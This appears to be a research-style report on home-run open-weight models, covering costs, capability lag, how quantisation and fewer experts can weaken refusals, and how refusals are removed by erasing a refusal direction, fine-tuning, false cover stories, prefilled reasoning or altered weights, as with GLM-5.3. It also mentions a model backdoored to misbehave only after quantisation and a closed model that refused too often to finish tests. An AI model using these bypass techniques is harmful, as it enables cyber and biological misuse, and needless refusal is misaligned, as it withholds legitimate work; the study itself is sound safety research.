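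Hosted prices may rise. *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, summarises an informal June analysis by Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla. They estimate that the number of tokens the world's computers can produce grows three- to fourfold a year, while demand grows about tenfold. A shortage could push prices up, but hosts would have to charge 33 times as much for V4-Flash for the $5,000 machine to break even.

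### Why people run models at home anyway

Most people who buy such a machine do so for reasons other than saving money on tokens, and a common one is privacy. A lawyer with confidential files or a patient with a medical question may not want to send them to a company. The OpenRouter marketplace adds another party, because it passes the request to one of dozens of hosts, each with its own rules about keeping data. With a local model and no online tools, the text stays on the machine.

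A local model has no usage limits. Subscriptions to hosted models usually cap daily or weekly use, and paying by the token makes a runaway agent expensive. A person who owns the machine can let an agent try the same task 50 times overnight and pay only for the electricity.

The third reason is that nobody else can withdraw or change a model stored on the user's own disk. Customers who asked DeepSeek for V4-Pro after mid-September got answers from V4.1-Flash. Hosted models can also change under the same name. OpenRouter's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017* (2026) page records that DeepSeek's service name "deepseek-flash" now refers to a version from 17 October. The new version may well be better, but a business that has spent weeks testing its prompts on the old one has to test them again. Different hosts of the same model can also behave differently. Of three hosts near the top of *DeepSeek V4 Flash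 0731 API Pricing & Speed*, two passed all five of the site's basic checks, while the other passed only three and was much slower, at 15 tokens per second.

Local models also work without a connection. In the introduction to *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model on the phone, with no signal. He also describes a Māori broadcaster that builds its own speech models, under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that made them. He argues that neither the farmers nor the broadcaster could have rented what they needed. Many hobbyists like to experiment, and some users want a model they can alter or that no company monitors.

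### How capable is a model that fits at home?

In August 2025, Epoch AI compared models that can run on a single gaming card, the RTX 5090, with the best models anywhere. It used two sets of difficult exam questions, an index that combines several tests, and a ranking based on users' votes. The models that fit on the card matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier.

One of these small models, an updated Qwen3-30B-A3B that Alibaba released at the end of July 2025, scored 53 on the combined index. OpenAI's o1, then one of the strongest models in the world, had scored 52 in December 2024. The small model still trailed o1 on GPQA's science questions, with 71% against 75%.

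Epoch AI warns that the practical lag may be longer, because developers of small open models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks. Such tuning can improve a model's performance on the kinds of questions in a test without improving its other work equally.

Newer figures suggest that the lag on a single card hasn't shrunk much. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one scale. Alibaba's hosted version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, released in February 2026, scores 144.9, while OpenAI's o3, released ten months earlier, scores 147.3. The Qwen score is very uncertain, with a plausible range of 141 to 151, but a lag of somewhat under a year fits both studies.

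A 128 GB machine can hold larger models. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* tracks the best open-weight model that could run on the most expensive MacBook Pro at five tokens per second or more. The best model's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another combination of benchmarks, rose from 10 in May 2024 to 47 in May 2026. The laptop's maximum memory stayed at 128 GB throughout, so it couldn't hold larger models. Its memory bandwidth grew by about half, which made models run faster, but nearly all of the gain in score came from better models.

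The article goes too far when it converts this into a doubling of intelligence every 10.7 months and compares it with Moore's law. An index score of 20 doesn't mean twice the ability of a score of 10, just as 20 degrees isn't twice as hot as 10.

Progress was also smoother than the article's five snapshots suggest (10, 16, 14, 33 and 47). The article attributes the jump from 14 to 33 to the arrival of sparse MoE models with gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, but much of it came from training models to reason, and MoE mainly allowed larger models to run at a comfortable speed. The article's choice for March 2025, Llama 3.3 70B, wasn't the strongest model that fitted on the laptop at the time. Even Qwen 2.5 72B, its choice for the previous October, scored higher. Epoch AI's table also includes QwQ-32B, a dense model from March 2025 that would have fitted easily and that Alibaba trained to reason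 at length before answering. On an older version of the index it scored 48, compared with 26 for an ordinary Qwen model of the same size from six months earlier and 49 for the later gpt-oss-20b.

The best laptop score rose by 14 points in the seven months to May 2026, or two points a month. Four-bit rounding typically lowers a dense model's score by one to three points, which is roughly two to six weeks of progress at that rate. The setback is probably longer on long agent tasks, where rounding does more damage.

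The best model the laptop can run has improved again since May. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the July version of V4-Flash overtook DeepSeek's much larger V4-Pro on independent tests. DeepSeek trained the model further without changing its architecture, so a copy rounded in the same way still fits in 128 GB. According to Willison, Artificial Analysis also ranked the new version above MiniMax M3, which has 428 billion parameters.

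V4.1-Flash, which followed in September, is too big for the 128 GB laptop. It has 552 billion parameters, not counting its lookup memory, and these would take up about 170 GB at the 2.44 bits per weight used in the laptop build of V4-Flash. People with 128 GB machines will keep getting better models only as long as developers keep releasing good ones that fit.

### How far behind are open models of any size?

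The strongest open-weight models are much closer to the frontier than those that can run on consumer hardware. Epoch AI found that the strongest ones trailed the frontier by an average of about three months in October 2025, and by four months from January to May 2026. The second gap was 8 ECI points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Raschka's December comparison also shows that most of the earlier flagship open-weight models he highlights were two to six months behind on the day of their release. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 and Kimi K3 was 95. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind on 4 November 2026, but its lag had grown to 93 days by 3 December because no better open model had come out in the 29 days between. Any figure for the lag therefore depends on how recently an open model came out. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo,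 was 177 days behind.

The lag between open and closed models also differs by skill. The research organisation METR measures the length of the tasks, in human working time, that an AI model can complete with a 50% success rate. From METR's data, Mozilla calculates that open models lag by about 4.4 months and estimates that closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can. In Mozilla's trend lines, task length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends held, open models would catch up in about 11 months, but the lag on Epoch AI's general index grew slightly between October and May.

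The gap is even wider on some specialised tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reports a lag of about seven months in visual reasoning, measured with photographs of partly assembled IKEA furniture. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a similar lag in computer security.

| Date of finding | Which open models | What the test measures | Lag behind closed models | Source |
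|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Small enough for one gaming card | General ability | 6–12 months | Epoch AI |
| October 2025 | Any size | General ability | About 3 months | Epoch AI |
| May 2026 | Any size | General ability | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| September 2026 | Any size | Length of tasks | 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| September 2026 | Any size | Visual reasoning | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
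| December 2026 | Any size | General ability | 93 days | Raschka |

Tuning to benchmarks may explain part of this pattern. Developers have little reason to train a model on furniture assembly, so that test may reflect ability more accurately than a general index of well-known benchmarks. Open models could also be weaker at understanding images. To keep its comparison fair over time, SemiAnalysis divides language models into eras and judges each era's models by the benchmarks that mattered then, since a test stops distinguishing between models once most of them do well on it.

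The figures that cover models of any size do not show what a $5,000 machine can do. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the model behind the 93-day figure, needs 1,400 GB at four bits. Customers can use it through a hosting service, but a home user has to choose a smaller model, which is probably further behind, and then quantise it.

All of these lags are also measured against models that the public can use. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, in which case open models are further behind the strongest existing systems than the table shows. This doesn't affect the choice between a home machine and a hosted service, because private models aren't for sale.

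## Does quantisation itself weaken refusals?

Rounding a model's weights so that it fits on a home computer changes nearly all of them, including those behind its refusals. The effect on refusals is too small to measure in many 4-bit builds. But some builds refuse far fewer harmful requests than the original model, a few refuse more, and the usual quality tests can't detect these differences.

### Why refusals could be fragile

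Whether a model refuses depends largely on the first few tokens of its reply. A reply that opens with "I can't help" usually continues as a refusal, while one that opens with "Sure, here is" usually continues as an answer. The two openings may be almost equally likely. If the original model gives a refusing first token a probability of 51% and a compliant one 49%, a rounding error from quantisation that moves two points from the first to the second can reverse the whole reply. Perplexity would barely change, because it averages over thousands of tokens.

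Refusal also depends on a small part of the model's internal activity. At each layer, the model represents the text so far as a list of thousands of numbers. Earlier research, summarised by Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, found that a single direction in this space largely controls whether a model refuses. A rounding error that pushes the activity along that direction could change refusals while leaving other abilities intact. (Researchers have also shown that an attacker can build a model that behaves well at full precision and misbehaves only after someone quantises it.)

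### Refusals can fall while quality holds

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested whether good quality scores justify skipping safety tests. The study compared 45 quantised builds with six higher-precision models. The largest models have about 7 billion parameters. A build counted as a hidden danger if its quality score fell by no more than two points while its refusals of harmful requests fell by at least ten points.

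Nine builds met that definition, with refusals down by 12 to 68 points. The largest drops were in three 4-bit builds of very small models: Llama 3.2 1B lost 68 points with GPTQ and 62 with AWQ, and Phi-2 lost 55 with GPTQ. Seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds were hidden dangers. Two others, both of Qwen2.5-1.5B, lost quality as well as refusals, so a quality test would have caught them. Only the two builds of Qwen2.5-7B passed.

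The GGUF formats did much better. The last column of the table uses a separate measure, in which another language model judged whether each reply was a refusal.

| Format | Builds | Hidden dangers | Largest change in judged refusals, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 4 | 0 | 2.6 |
| Q6_K | 6 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Q5_K_M | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Q4_K_M | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 1 | 8.2 |
| Q2_K | 6 | 1 | 16.4 |
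| AWQ (4-bit) | 5 | 3 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ (4-bit) | 6 | 4 | 51.4 |

The smaller falls among the nine are less certain than the large ones. Kadadekar also counted refusals with a program that looks for typical refusal phrases, and this count could differ widely from the judge's, as it did by 65 points for the Q4_K_M build of Mistral 7B. A fall of 12 or 16 points in the Mistral builds could therefore partly reflect a change of wording. Falls of 50 points or more are harder to attribute to wording, since the judge also recorded changes of that size. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabelled 11,470 replies and agreed with the first on 90% of them, and all nine builds kept their classification.

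The quality scores have a weakness too. The main one, BERTScore, measures how closely a reply resembles a reference text, and it rose by about eight points in the two Llama 3.2 1B builds. Rounding is unlikely to have made that model better, so the increase probably reflected a change of style. Anyone checking builds with this kind of score would still have approved them. Kadadekar paired each quality measure with each safety measure, and in all 36 pairs the two rose together in some models and moved in opposite directions in others.

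Examining the models' internals didn't identify the dangerous builds either. The refusal direction barely changed from the original in every AWQ and GPTQ build tested (a similarity above 0.97, where 1 means identical). The neurons that respond most differently to harmful and harmless prompts had 1.39 times as much rounding error as the rest, but this was equally true of the builds that still refused.

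### Is it rounding, or any error of that size?

A 4-bit build differs from its original by millions of small errors. Any errors of that size might weaken refusals, or the effect might depend on their particular pattern. Kaya designed an experiment to distinguish these possibilities, using three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, and wrote down the main tests before collecting the data for them.

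Kaya compared each original model with its quantised builds in two settings. In the "forced start", Kaya gave the model 562 harmful requests, each with the first eight tokens of a compliant reply already supplied, and measured how often it went on to produce harmful content. In the "free start", Kaya gave the model 400 jailbreak prompts, which wrap a harmful request in text meant to get past refusals, and supplied none of the reply.

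The default 4-bit build of Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content after 24.2% of forced starts, compared with 18.0% for the original, but showed no significant change with a free start. The 4-bit build of Llama-3.2-3B behaved like the original after a forced start but complied with fewer of the jailbreak prompts, 34.8% compared with 45.0%. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change in either setting.

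The Llama build also refused 15.2% of harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, up from 9.5%, so it had probably become more sensitive to the style rather than better at recognising harm.

To separate the size of the errors from their pattern, Kaya subtracted the original weights, W, from the restored 4-bit weights to get the rounding error, E, and then built a series of artificial models:

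altered weights = W + a × E

Setting a = 1 reproduces the 4-bit build. Setting a = −1 keeps the size of every error but reverses its sign, and setting a = ½ or 2 halves or doubles the errors. Kaya also made six random versions for each case, three by shuffling the errors within small blocks of weights and three by replacing them with random noise of the same overall size. The table shows the change in harmful or compliant replies, in percentage points.

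| Change to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit build | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Half the error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the error | +10.7 | −17.8 |
| Opposite sign | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Average of six random versions | +0.4 | −1.1 |

If any error of that size had the same effect, the random and reversed versions would have moved the models in the same direction as the real build. Instead the random versions averaged close to zero, and reversing the errors appeared to reverse the effect. (Neither reversed result is significant by itself, but both differ clearly from the real builds.)

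A simple approximation would produce this pattern. If each weight's error nudges the tendency to refuse a little up or down, then

total change ≈ sum over all weights of (error × effect of that weight on refusals)

Reversing the sign of every error reverses the sign of the sum, and doubling every error doubles the sum. When the errors are random, the positive and negative terms tend to cancel, but rarely exactly. Each build has different errors, so the remainder differs between builds and may favour either refusing or complying.

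Real rounding errors may therefore affect the model no differently from random ones. Individual random versions moved Llama-3.2-3B by between −7.3 and +6.5 points, and the three shuffled versions had, on average, about half the effect of the real build. Six random versions are too few to show how unusual the real build is. The experiment does rule out that 4-bit errors always push a given model in the same direction.

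The number of bits is a poor guide for the same reason. The table compares several formats on the two models that changed. A dash means Kaya gives no result for that combination.

| Build | Bits per weight | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 8.5 | +0.7 | −1.3 |
| Q4_K_M | 5.0 | −1.2 | +2.5 |
| 4-bit, smaller blocks | 5.0 | +4.1 | – |
| Default 4-bit | 4.5 | +6.2 | −10.3 |
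| AWQ | 4.5 | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| GPTQ | 4.5 | Build failed | −5.2 |
| MXFP4 | 4.25 | −0.7 | −16.0 |

At 5.0 bits per weight, Q4_K_M did not change Qwen2.5-3B's behaviour, but another format did. MXFP4 damaged both models' general predictions the most, yet it did not change Qwen2.5-3B's refusals. In Llama-3.2-3B, even the half-size error cut compliance by 5.8 points while barely affecting text prediction, so a perplexity test would probably have missed the change.

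### Very low precision and unsafe sample data

The risk does seem to grow below four bits. In *Q-resafe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) quantised Llama-2-7B-Chat to several bit widths and measured the share of replies that were harmful. With AWQ, the share rose from 10.5% at eight bits to 17.4% at four, 29.5% at three and 38.6% at two. It also rose with each reduction under three other methods. This agrees with the larger changes that Kadadekar found in Q3_K_S and Q2_K builds. A larger quantisation error can move a build's behaviour further from the original's, though the direction isn't predictable.

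In its main results, *Q-resafe* reports harmful reply rates of 0.3% for the original Llama-2 and 42.4% for the 4-bit AWQ build. These figures are not directly comparable, because the second comes from a test that varies how the program picks each token, which also makes the original model answer more harmful requests. Under the same six settings, the original gave harmful replies to 18 to 30% of requests and the AWQ build to 30 to 42%. Within each setting, the AWQ build's rate was 4.5 to 17.3 percentage points higher.

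Even that may not all come from rounding. The 8-bit AWQ builds did almost as badly as the 4-bit ones, although their permitted values are about sixteen times closer together. For Gemma-7B, the other model in the study, the rise was 5.6 to 7.3 points at eight bits and 5.7 to 7.5 at four. Some other difference between the original and the quantised copies, perhaps in the software, could explain why the 8-bit and 4-bit results were so similar.

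Chen and colleagues also varied the text used during quantisation. With a method called AQLM, a 4-bit Llama-2 gave harmful replies to 18.5% of requests after ten ordinary examples, but to 77.4% after ten examples of harmful requests with compliant answers. AQLM, as they used it, also trains the model further on the examples, so this result is as much about training as about rounding. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that models' safety declined only slightly when they were trained on text they had written themselves, and much more when they were trained on new material. This suggests that the content of the training data causes most of the decline.

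### Why the studies disagree

Some studies find almost no effect. *Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026) tested six models of 1.7 to 9 billion parameters on 313 harmful requests. Qwen3-8B gave harmful replies to 6.7% of them at sixteen bits and 5.4% at four. Gemma 2 9B did so for 2.2% at both, and no model's rate rose by more than three percentage points at eight or four bits. *Stochastic Monkeys at Play* (2024) also found that 8-bit quantisation preserved safety, but that 4-bit weights tended to reduce it, by 10.5% in Llama 3.

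Differences between builds probably explain much of this. Two people can apply AWQ to the same model with different software and sample text and get different errors. The refusal rate of Kadadekar's AWQ build of the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 fell by 23 points, while Kaya's AWQ build of that model showed no significant change. Neither study found a significant loss of refusals with Q4_K_M, but Kaya could not identify a property that would predict this.

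The studies also used different requests. Kadadekar measured refusals of plain harmful requests, while Kaya used elaborate jailbreaks in the free-start condition, where the model wrote its reply without a supplied opening. Even within Kaya's study, one build changed only when the opening was supplied, and another changed only in the free-start condition.

Kaya and the judge model often disagreed about whether a reply was harmful. Kaya labelled 800 replies by hand, without knowing which build had written them. After adjustment for how Kaya had chosen the sample, 38% of Qwen2.5-3B's forced-start replies contained harmful content by Kaya's labels, compared with 21% by the judge model's. Most replies were cut off at 128 tokens, often just as the model was starting to comply, and Kaya tended to label these harmful while the judge model tended not to. The estimated effect of 4-bit rounding was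 19.4 points using Kaya's labels, with a wide margin of error, and 6.2 points using the judge model's.

A count of refusal phrases can mislead even more. One model that Prosvirnin and colleagues tested, a Qwen3 variant with extra safety training, responds to illegal requests by noting that they are illegal and offering an alternative. The phrase counter recorded no refusals, but the grader marked only about a third of the replies as harmful.

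Labels on individual prompts are also unstable. Kaya's 8-bit builds predicted text almost exactly as well as the originals, but in two of the three models over 90% of forced-start replies were worded differently. The judge's label changed on 3 to 10% of prompts, in both directions, so the overall rates barely changed. A few examples of a quantised model answering something the original refused are therefore very weak evidence that quantisation weakens refusals.

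Small tests can also exaggerate an effect. On Kaya's first 200 jailbreak prompts, the 4-bit Qwen3-4B complied 10 percentage points more often than the original. On the 400 new prompts, the difference shrank to 3.8 points and was no longer significant.

Prosvirnin and colleagues argue that quantisation can damage a model internally without changing its replies. They examined which words a model's internal state favours just before it starts replying. In three ordinary Qwen3 models quantised to four bits, words associated with compliance became somewhat more prominent on dangerous prompts. They call this the main vulnerability of quantised models, but their tests found no matching rise in harmful replies. The shift might matter under a stronger jailbreak, which they didn't test.

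### Repairing refusals during quantisation

The maker of a build can try to restore the safety behaviour lost in quantisation. *Q-resafe* describes a method in which the original model and the quantised one answer the same prompts, and the quantised model is then trained to favour the original's answers over its own. To limit side effects, the method changes only the weights with the most influence on safety. It scores each weight by multiplying its value by how strongly a small change to it would affect the model's answers.

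A 4-bit Llama-2 gave harmful replies to 42.2% of requests. Changing the top 60% of its weights reduced this to 1.8% and took 1.2 hours on a graphics card. Changing only the top 20% took half an hour but reduced it only to 13.9%. At two bits, the repaired model still gave harmful replies to 12.4% of requests, compared with 37 to 82% for the other methods.

Later methods try to preserve safety during quantisation rather than repair it afterwards. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) adds a safety term to the quantisation objective. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) protects the most important weights and tests safety in English, Korean and Arabic.

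Training a model on new data often weakens its refusals, even when the data is harmless. *Q-realign* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses rounding to repair this damage, choosing the settings so that harmful and harmless requests again produce clearly different internal activity. Across versions of Llama-2 trained on data with varying amounts of harmful material, the method reduced the average share of harmful replies from 37% to 8%, while accuracy fell by less than a point. The process takes under 40 minutes on one gaming card. However, the main results use eight bits, which leave more freedom to adjust the model than two or three.

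### What about large mixture-of-experts models?

Nearly all of this evidence comes from dense models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, whereas the owner of a 128 GB machine may run an MoE model with 284 billion parameters at 2.4 bits per weight. Tests of compressed MoE models often don't measure refusals. *Benchmarking Composable Compression Techniques in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) reports that Q4_K_M raises the perplexity of Qwen3-30B-A3B by only 0.7%. Its comparison of builds covers mathematics, knowledge, coding, tool use and long texts, but not harmful requests.

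*SafeStart* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues, 2026), a study of a different way to save memory traffic, includes one direct test of quantisation. On 472 harmful requests wrapped in a jailbreak, the official 4-bit GPTQ build of Qwen1.5-MoE, a model with 14 billion parameters, gave harmful replies 8.5 percentage points less often than the original, despite losing some accuracy. This result covers a single build of an old model, and a drop in harmful replies can come with more refusals of harmless requests, as it did in Kaya's Llama build.

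Running fewer experts per token, the study's main subject, can weaken refusals much more. With three experts per token instead of four, Qwen1.5-MoE gave harmful replies to 65.0% of the same requests, up from 46.6%. Measured with human labels, the rise was 13.6 points instead of 18.4. The model's score on a broad knowledge test fell by less than two points. Of the 101 replies that turned harmful, 92 differed from the original reply at the first token.

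This matters for home users because llama.cpp lets them reduce the number of experts with a single setting. Dan Woods's laptop version of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B ran four experts per layer instead of ten, a much larger cut than the one above. It is unknown whether that cut weakened the model's refusals, and the effect varies a lot between models. With a quarter fewer experts per token, gpt-oss-20b showed no significant change under this jailbreak, and Qwen3-30B-A3B gave fewer harmful replies.

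How a model weights its experts seems to explain part of the difference. Some routers rescale the chosen experts' weights so they always add up to one. Without rescaling, removing an expert also shrinks the combined output of the rest. Every model without rescaling became significantly more compliant at some reduced number of experts. Among the four with rescaling, only Qwen3-30B-A3B became significantly more compliant, and only with two of its eight experts left, when its accuracy had collapsed.

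Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues found a remedy that takes little extra compute. The program runs all the experts while reading the prompt and writing the first eight tokens, then switches to the smaller number. This keeps the change in harmful replies between −2.1 and +1.3 points in the three worst-affected models. A jailbreak that dictates the opening words of the reply can still get around this protection.

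Existing results give reasons both to expect and to doubt that heavy quantisation weakens refusals in MoE models. Large models keep more of their general ability at low precision, and builds like antirez's store attention and the shared experts at eight bits, which may also protect refusals. But an importance matrix made from ordinary chat contains few harmful requests, so the quantisation program may round the weights that matter for refusals more coarsely. The released version of gpt-oss avoids this problem because OpenAI trained it in the format people download.

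### Testing a build against its original

A useful test gives the same prompts to both versions, with the same settings, and counts the changes in each direction. In Kaya's test of Llama-3.2-3B, 54 of 400 jailbreak prompts succeeded only with the original and 13 only with the 4-bit build:

change = (13 − 54) ÷ 400 = −10.3 points

If rounding had no net effect, the 67 changed labels would split roughly evenly. The margin of error depends on how many labels change and on the number of prompts, n:

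95% margin ≈ 2 × √(share of labels that changed ÷ n)

Here 17% of the labels changed, so 400 prompts give a margin of error of about 4 points. With 50 prompts the margin would be about 12 points, and even a shift as large as Llama's could be missed.

Kaya recommends running an 8-bit build through the same test to show how much labels vary when rounding has almost no effect. The prompts should include plain harmful requests, jailbreaks and harmless requests that sound alarming, since a build can change on one kind and not another. Kadadekar suggests a quicker first check that looks for the loss of stock opening phrases, which builds tend to lose along with their refusals. A score based on this flagged all nine hidden dangers and one near miss, and cleared 23 of the 45 builds. But Kadadekar tuned the score on those same builds, so it may work less well on others.

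Such tests take little computing power for small models. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues ran and judged 1,416 requests in minutes on one professional graphics card, and Kaya did the entire study on a Mac with 16 GB of memory. DeepSeek-V4-Flash is harder to test because the original model takes up 162 GB, too much for a machine that needs the smaller build. The machine's owner could send the prompts to a hosted copy of the original, but the host may filter requests or add its own instructions. The comparison would then measure the effects of those safeguards as well as those of quantisation.

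## How easily do users remove refusals, and does the expert structure matter?

Quantisation changes refusals only by accident, and someone who deliberately removes them can reduce them far more. When Anthropic did this to GLM-5.3 in September 2026, the share of clearly harmful requests that the model declined fell from over 90% to between 2% and 12%. The work cost a few thousand dollars, but downloading a copy that someone else has altered this way is free.

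### Why refusal training is shallow

A language model gets most of its knowledge from training on trillions of tokens of general text. Refusal training comes later and uses far less data. It changes whether the model answers but does not remove the underlying knowledge of chemistry or programming.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared chat models with the versions that existed before safety training. The two differed mainly in the probabilities of the first few tokens of a reply. When the researchers gave the earlier version the opening words of a refusal, it went on to refuse almost as reliably as the safety-trained one.

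In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion parameters and found that, in each, a single direction in the model's internal activity largely controls refusal. Erasing this direction stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

Further training can undo refusals too, with very little data. In 2023 Qi, Zeng and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's customisation service, for less than $0.20 (*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*). The model then answered a wide range of harmful requests. That year Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish also retrained Meta's Llama 2 chat models on a single graphics card, for under $200 each. The largest, with 70 billion parameters, then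 refused only about 1% of harmful requests on two tests.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, later found several independent directions that each affect refusal, so erasing one may not remove every refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that a model represents whether a request is harmful separately from whether to refuse it. Training models to accept harmful requests hardly changed their internal signal for harm.

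These findings have not made refusals much harder to remove, but they suggest why a more durable safeguard would have to affect more of the model's behaviour than the first words of a reply.

### What Anthropic found in GLM-5.3

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August 2026 and published the weights two weeks later. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in Anthropic's tests, simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64 to 100% of simulated trials, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

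The range covers three techniques, which *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) describes separately. Anthropic tried each one 50 times in a simulated world. GLM-5.3 refused when asked directly to attack a critical system.

| Technique, in general terms | GLM-5.3 complied | Can a customer try it on hosted Claude? |
|---|---|---|
| A false cover story | 64% | Yes, and Claude refused |
| Supplying the start of the model's own reasoning | 92% | No, the service doesn't allow it |
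| Altering the weights | 100% | No, the weights aren't available |

Only the cover story compares the two companies' models on equal terms. The other two rows show what a person can do with a model file on their own disk, and the results would probably be similar for other open-weight models with ordinary refusal training. The 100% figure applies only to a copy with altered weights. With 50 trials per technique, the figures are somewhat rough, and the first has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

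Many reports give the price of removing GLM-5.3's refusals as about $1,200, but Anthropic spent more than that. According to Vonk, the company used about 2,200 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics card working for an hour), at a cost of roughly $4,400. The lower figure comes from a footnote, which estimates that a team with experience of such work would need about 600 GPU-hours. Both figures assume the same rental price:

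2,200 hours × $2 = $4,400, and 600 hours × $2 = $1,200

A capable team paid $4,400 the first time, and $1,200 is an estimate of what a practised team would pay. Neither figure includes wages. The altered model scored as well as the original on science questions.

These sums are higher than the $200 that Lermen and colleagues needed in 2023, mostly because GLM-5.3 has more than ten times as many parameters as the largest Llama 2. Altering a model takes at least as much memory as running it, so large MoE models are more expensive to tamper with. But a criminal group or a curious programmer can still afford to do it, and they don't need to own the machines.

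### How much does Anthropic's interest matter?

Both sides of the dispute have a financial interest. Anthropic sells access to closed models and GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor, while NVIDIA sells the chips that run open models. A Newsroom America article (2026) on the dispute contrasts Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, with NVIDIA's Jensen Huang, who wants the United States to develop more open models.

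The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, also tested GLM-5.3 and published its assessment on 17 September, twelve days before Anthropic. According to Vonk, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far, but put it about four months behind the best American models.

This sounds milder than Anthropic's warning that the model builds working attacks almost as often as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release. The table compares results on ExploitBench, where a model has to turn each of 41 known flaws in Google Chrome's JavaScript engine into a working attack. Baptista and Chen report the figures in the last row.

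| Tester | What the score counts | GLM-5.3 | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Complete attacks, over all attempts | 50 of 410 | 56 of 410 (Claude Mythos Preview) |
| CAISI | Best of three attempts, with partial credit | 61.1% | 100% (best US score) |
| Z.ai | The company's own measurement | 54.4% | 78.0% (Claude Mythos 5) |

Anthropic found almost no difference between GLM-5.3 and a model it had announced five months earlier. CAISI compared GLM-5.3 with the best American models of September and found a gap of four months, which agrees quite well with Anthropic's result. Epoch AI used a wider set of security tests and estimated a longer lag of six to seven months.

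Anthropic and CAISI both switched off the American models' safeguards for these tests, which the public can't do. Baptista and Chen describe Mythos 5 as a version of Claude Fable 5 that lacks its cybersecurity safeguards and that Anthropic offers only to vetted organisations. A less capable model that anyone can use may therefore matter more to an attacker than a more capable one that requires vetting.

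CAISI, which does not share Anthropic's commercial interest, supports the company's main point about how well the safeguards hold. In July, after testing the previous model, GLM-5.2, CAISI (2026) concluded that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, no matter how well those safeguards resist jailbreaks.

Z.ai says it held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). It also says it added screening of risky requests, monitoring of the model's work and training to reject malicious tasks (*China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence*, 2026). Screening and monitoring can protect Z.ai's hosted service, but the downloaded model comes only with the refusal training, which Anthropic removed.

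The smaller GLM-5.3 Flash is dangerous too. In one of Anthropic's sessions, it turned a known Chrome flaw into a working multi-step attack. A researcher spent 20 minutes on it and the model ran for eight hours, which would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. A four-bit copy is too big for a 128 GB laptop but fits easily on a 256 GB desktop Mac.

### Some models refuse little to begin with

For some kinds of request, there may be no refusals to remove. The most detailed evidence concerns GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026 and which two organisations tested that summer.

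In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 plainly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks. It still refused most of them when testers used the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks. The jailbreaks also tended to make its answers less detailed, and so often less useful.

CAISI then gave GLM-5.2 ten ExploitBench tasks, in which it worked as an agent for up to 300 turns, and it refused none of them. Security researchers routinely build attacks on known flaws, as do criminals, and nothing in the tasks shows which of them is asking. GLM-5.2 appears to respond more to openly stated bad intentions than to the danger of the work, so an attacker who doesn't state any may never be refused.

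GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models in the test, but much more often and in more detail than the American ones. CAISI scored willingness and detail here but did not check whether the answers were correct.

According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks that SaferAI, a non-profit, set it in offensive security and dual-use biology (work that could serve either research or weapons). Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the security tests on it.

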